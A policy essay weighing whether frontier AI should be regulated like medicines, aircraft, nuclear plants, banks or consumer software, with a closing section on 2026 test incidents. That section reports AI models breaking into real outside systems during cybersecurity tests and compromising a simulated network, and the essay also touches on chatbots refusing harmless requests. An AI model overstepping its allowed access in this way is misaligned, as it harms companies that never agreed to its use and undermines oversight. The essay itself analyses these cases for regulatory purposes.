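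American regulators have long stationed examiners at the largest banks, with mixed results. In 2012 dozens of examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase, but they missed a growing problem in its London office, where traders lost more than $6 billion. Federal Reserve supervisors found problems at Silicon Valley Bank but didn't get them fixed, and 31 of their warnings were still unresolved when the bank collapsed in March 2023. AI evaluators could fail in either way, so a law that puts them inside a company should also specify what they can see and what happens when the company ignores them.

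| Industry | What needs permission | What the applicant must show | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Selling each new medicine | Safety and effectiveness in trials | Reports of side effects; further studies |
| Aviation | Each new type of aircraft | Safety in ground and flight tests | Power to ground aircraft |
| Nuclear power | Building and operating each plant | That the risks are acceptably low | Resident inspectors |
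| Banking | Running a bank; in Britain, taking a senior post | Sound finances; fit managers | Examiners; stress tests |

All four are much stricter than the rules for ordinary software, but they work a little less well than their reputations suggest. Davies and Smakman cite an estimate that about 90% of bad reactions to drugs in Britain go unreported. They also cite a study that found companies missed the deadline for 47% of the follow-up studies required for European cancer drugs. Drug regulators are strictest before a product goes on sale and much weaker afterwards. That would be an awkward pattern to copy for AI models, because developers keep changing them.

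Their study also found that relying on industry fees can leave a regulator open to pressure from the companies it oversees. The AI Now Institute (2024), which wants to apply lessons from the FDA to AI regulation, shares this concern and says that regulatory hurdles for drugs have weakened competition.

Davies and Smakman conclude that regulators often need legal powers to gather evidence, which counts against waiting for better evidence before regulating AI. They also found that British rules on medicines and finance developed unevenly, usually after scandals. British banks mostly regulated themselves until 1979, and supervision stayed light until the financial crisis of 2007–8. These findings are good reasons to start with modest powers and improve them, but weaker reasons to copy the whole of drug regulation at once, since Britain didn't build it that way.

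### Why a model is not a medicine

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and leading authority on the FDA, has serious doubts about regulating AI models like drugs. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue that drug regulation works because experts know roughly what can go wrong and can count how often it does. A new drug might damage the liver, for example. Doctors know what liver damage looks like, can detect it with laboratory tests and can count the cases, but they don't know how often this particular drug will cause it.

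Nobody can draw up a similar list for frontier AI. Even with a familiar fear, that a model might help somebody make a biological weapon, nobody knows what the weapon would be, how the attacker would use it or how many people it would hurt. There may also be harms that nobody has thought of yet. Carpenter and colleagues point out that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems needed to count side effects. They also refer readers to a 2024 paper by Carpenter and Ezell for doubts about whether government barriers based on test results would be feasible.

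*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reaches a similar view of both medicine and aviation, partly because AI changes so quickly. In *Regulating AI*, an interview published by the American Enterprise Institute, Pethokoukis and Howell (2024) raise another difference. A drug maker keeps a good deal of control over how its medicine reaches patients, whereas other companies can use an open model to build products its developer never expected.

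All this weakens the comparison with medicines, but it doesn't mean AI should be regulated like a phone. If experts can't list the ways a product might cause a catastrophe, they can't be confident that the risk is small.

Carpenter wants the government to get better at estimating the damage AI disasters could cause. Since the attacks of September 2001, the federal government has shared the cost of extreme terrorism losses with private insurers. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers must estimate what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI. It would be cheap, since the whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

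It would also be incomplete, because the Treasury asks insurers how much an attack would cost, but a regulator would need to know how likely one was as well. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate the likelihood of AI disasters too. Underwriters would have almost no past cases to work from, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot remove this uncertainty.

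### The case for treating AI like software

Most people use AI to write, learn, translate and program. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, a Cato Institute paper, Inserra (2024) notes that about a third of people who used generative AI in September 2023 were using it to learn about a topic. He argues that most uses of AI should be "considered innocent until proven guilty", especially those involving speech. A regulator that decides which models people may use could also influence what those models say about politics, whereas the FDA has no comparable influence over people's opinions.

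Inserra adds that customers can switch chatbots more easily than social networks, because they don't leave their friends behind. If a chatbot is biased or refuses too many harmless requests, they can try another. This is a sensible argument against regulating a chatbot's opinions, but switching doesn't protect the victim of a cyberattack, because the attacker chooses which model to use.

A general-purpose tool is also hard to judge out of context. In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that a marketer and someone trying to steal passwords might make the same request to a model for a persuasive email. They concluded that many defences belong outside the model, for instance in email filters. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* similarly argues that rules for driverless cars won't suit military drones or misleading articles.

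Caution also has drawbacks, which are easy to overlook because nobody knows what a delayed product would have done. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could be worse than delaying a treatment for one disease, because the model might help with drug discovery, medical scans and much else. This is plausible if the new model is far better than the old one, but customers can use the old model while they wait, unlike patients whose disease has no existing treatment.

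Nuclear power is the standard example of how caution can hold back an industry. In the interview with Howell, Pethokoukis mentions that a new American reactor had just started up and no others were ready to follow, and he suggests that regulation was partly to blame. If it was, some of the added safety meant burning more coal and gas, which also kills people. Howell's example is the old rule that a man with a flag had to walk in front of every car. She says legislators were guarding against runaway horses, and pedestrians didn't learn how fast cars could go.

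Howell also points out that researchers recorded only 123 AI incidents in 2023, a tiny number compared with how often people used AI. That figure is now old, and a low rate of harm doesn't by itself justify light rules, because the severity of the worst accidents matters too. If one American flight in a million crashed, there would be about ten crashes a year, and few people would find that acceptable.

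The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants regulators to show first that a problem exists, with evidence that it is substantial and usually systemic. This is good advice for misleading adverts or biased hiring software, but for a possible catastrophe it could mean waiting until the catastrophe happens, roughly as America did before passing its drug law.

But these writers allow exceptions. Inserra accepts extreme caution for autonomous weapons, and thinks developers should stop their models from producing malware or instructions for biological weapons. The Competitive Enterprise Institute says that existential risks will probably need "special and potentially more aggressive solutions" if someone shows the danger is large enough. Frontier AI laws address similar dangers. So even people who favour the consumer yardstick don't apply it to everything a frontier model can do. Much of the remaining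 disagreement is about how much proof to demand and whether to trust developers to act voluntarily.

### Was light regulation of social media a mistake?

Using consumer technology as the yardstick assumes that its rules were about right, but Schiff thinks they weren't. "We failed on social media (and still are)," he wrote in September 2026, blaming Congress for leaving technology companies to regulate themselves. He said the same of foreign interference online. If he is right, a frontier AI law that matched the American rules for social networks would repeat the mistake.

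Researchers disagree about how much harm social media has done. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in depression among teenagers. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, replied that most studies have found small or mixed effects, and that unhappy teenagers may use social media more. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes the health of adolescents as a whole, though it recognised that some young people could be harmed. In one large experiment, people who gave up Facebook for four weeks felt only slightly better.

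That is a fair reply to anyone who treats the disaster as proven. But light regulation helped to create the uncertainty that its defenders now cite. The dispute has lasted so long partly because the companies hold the best data and have often kept it from researchers, which light regulation allowed.

Even if Schiff is right about the harm, it doesn't follow that Facebook should have needed a licence. An official who examined it in early 2004 would have found an online directory for Harvard students. The features people now worry about, such as recommendation algorithms tuned to hold users' attention, came later, and any harm they did was gradual. Regular inspection and access to data would have been more likely to catch the problem than a single approval at launch. The experience with social media therefore supports the independent monitors Schiff wants inside AI companies more than it supports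 licensing.

### Break-ins during tests

In 2026 it became possible to argue from real incidents, rather than imagined scenarios, that frontier models are unusually hazardous. Between the end of July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, the company judged that the models had acted recklessly but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

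On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose launch the US government had delayed in June, had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the newer models' safeguards, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The network also had no active defenders, so a real company with a competent security team would be harder to compromise.

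These results largely meet the Competitive Enterprise Institute's demand for evidence, at least for hacking, but they provide no direct evidence about biological weapons. They also show why phones and apps are a poor guide to this danger. Unlike a search engine, a model can break into other companies' systems while its engineers are testing it. The victim may be a company that never bought the product or agreed to its terms, whereas much consumer law protects customers. Nuclear and aviation rules also protect people who live near a power plant or under a flight path.

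The results don't show that an ordinary chatbot is dangerous to the person using it. Public versions have safeguards, and many people use cheaper models that can't do what the strongest ones can. The results also don't show how often a released model will contribute to a serious attack.

When an AI system has a billion users, even rare misuse and small filter error rates matter. Suppose each user makes one request a day. If one request in a billion led to a serious cyberattack, there would be 365 such attacks a year. If a regulator responded by requiring a filter that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests, the filter would turn away about ten million a day. Someone would have to decide how many students and programmers it is worth inconveniencing to stop one attack.

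Checking the age or identity of everyone who uses a chatbot would not have prevented Anthropic's break-ins, because they happened during tests. Approval before public release could have come too late. A rule to prevent such incidents would have to cover how developers and their contractors run tests, for example by making them confirm that a powerful model is cut off from the internet before they tell it to attack something. Customers would hardly notice such a rule, and its closest parallels are the safety procedures in laboratories that handle dangerous germs.
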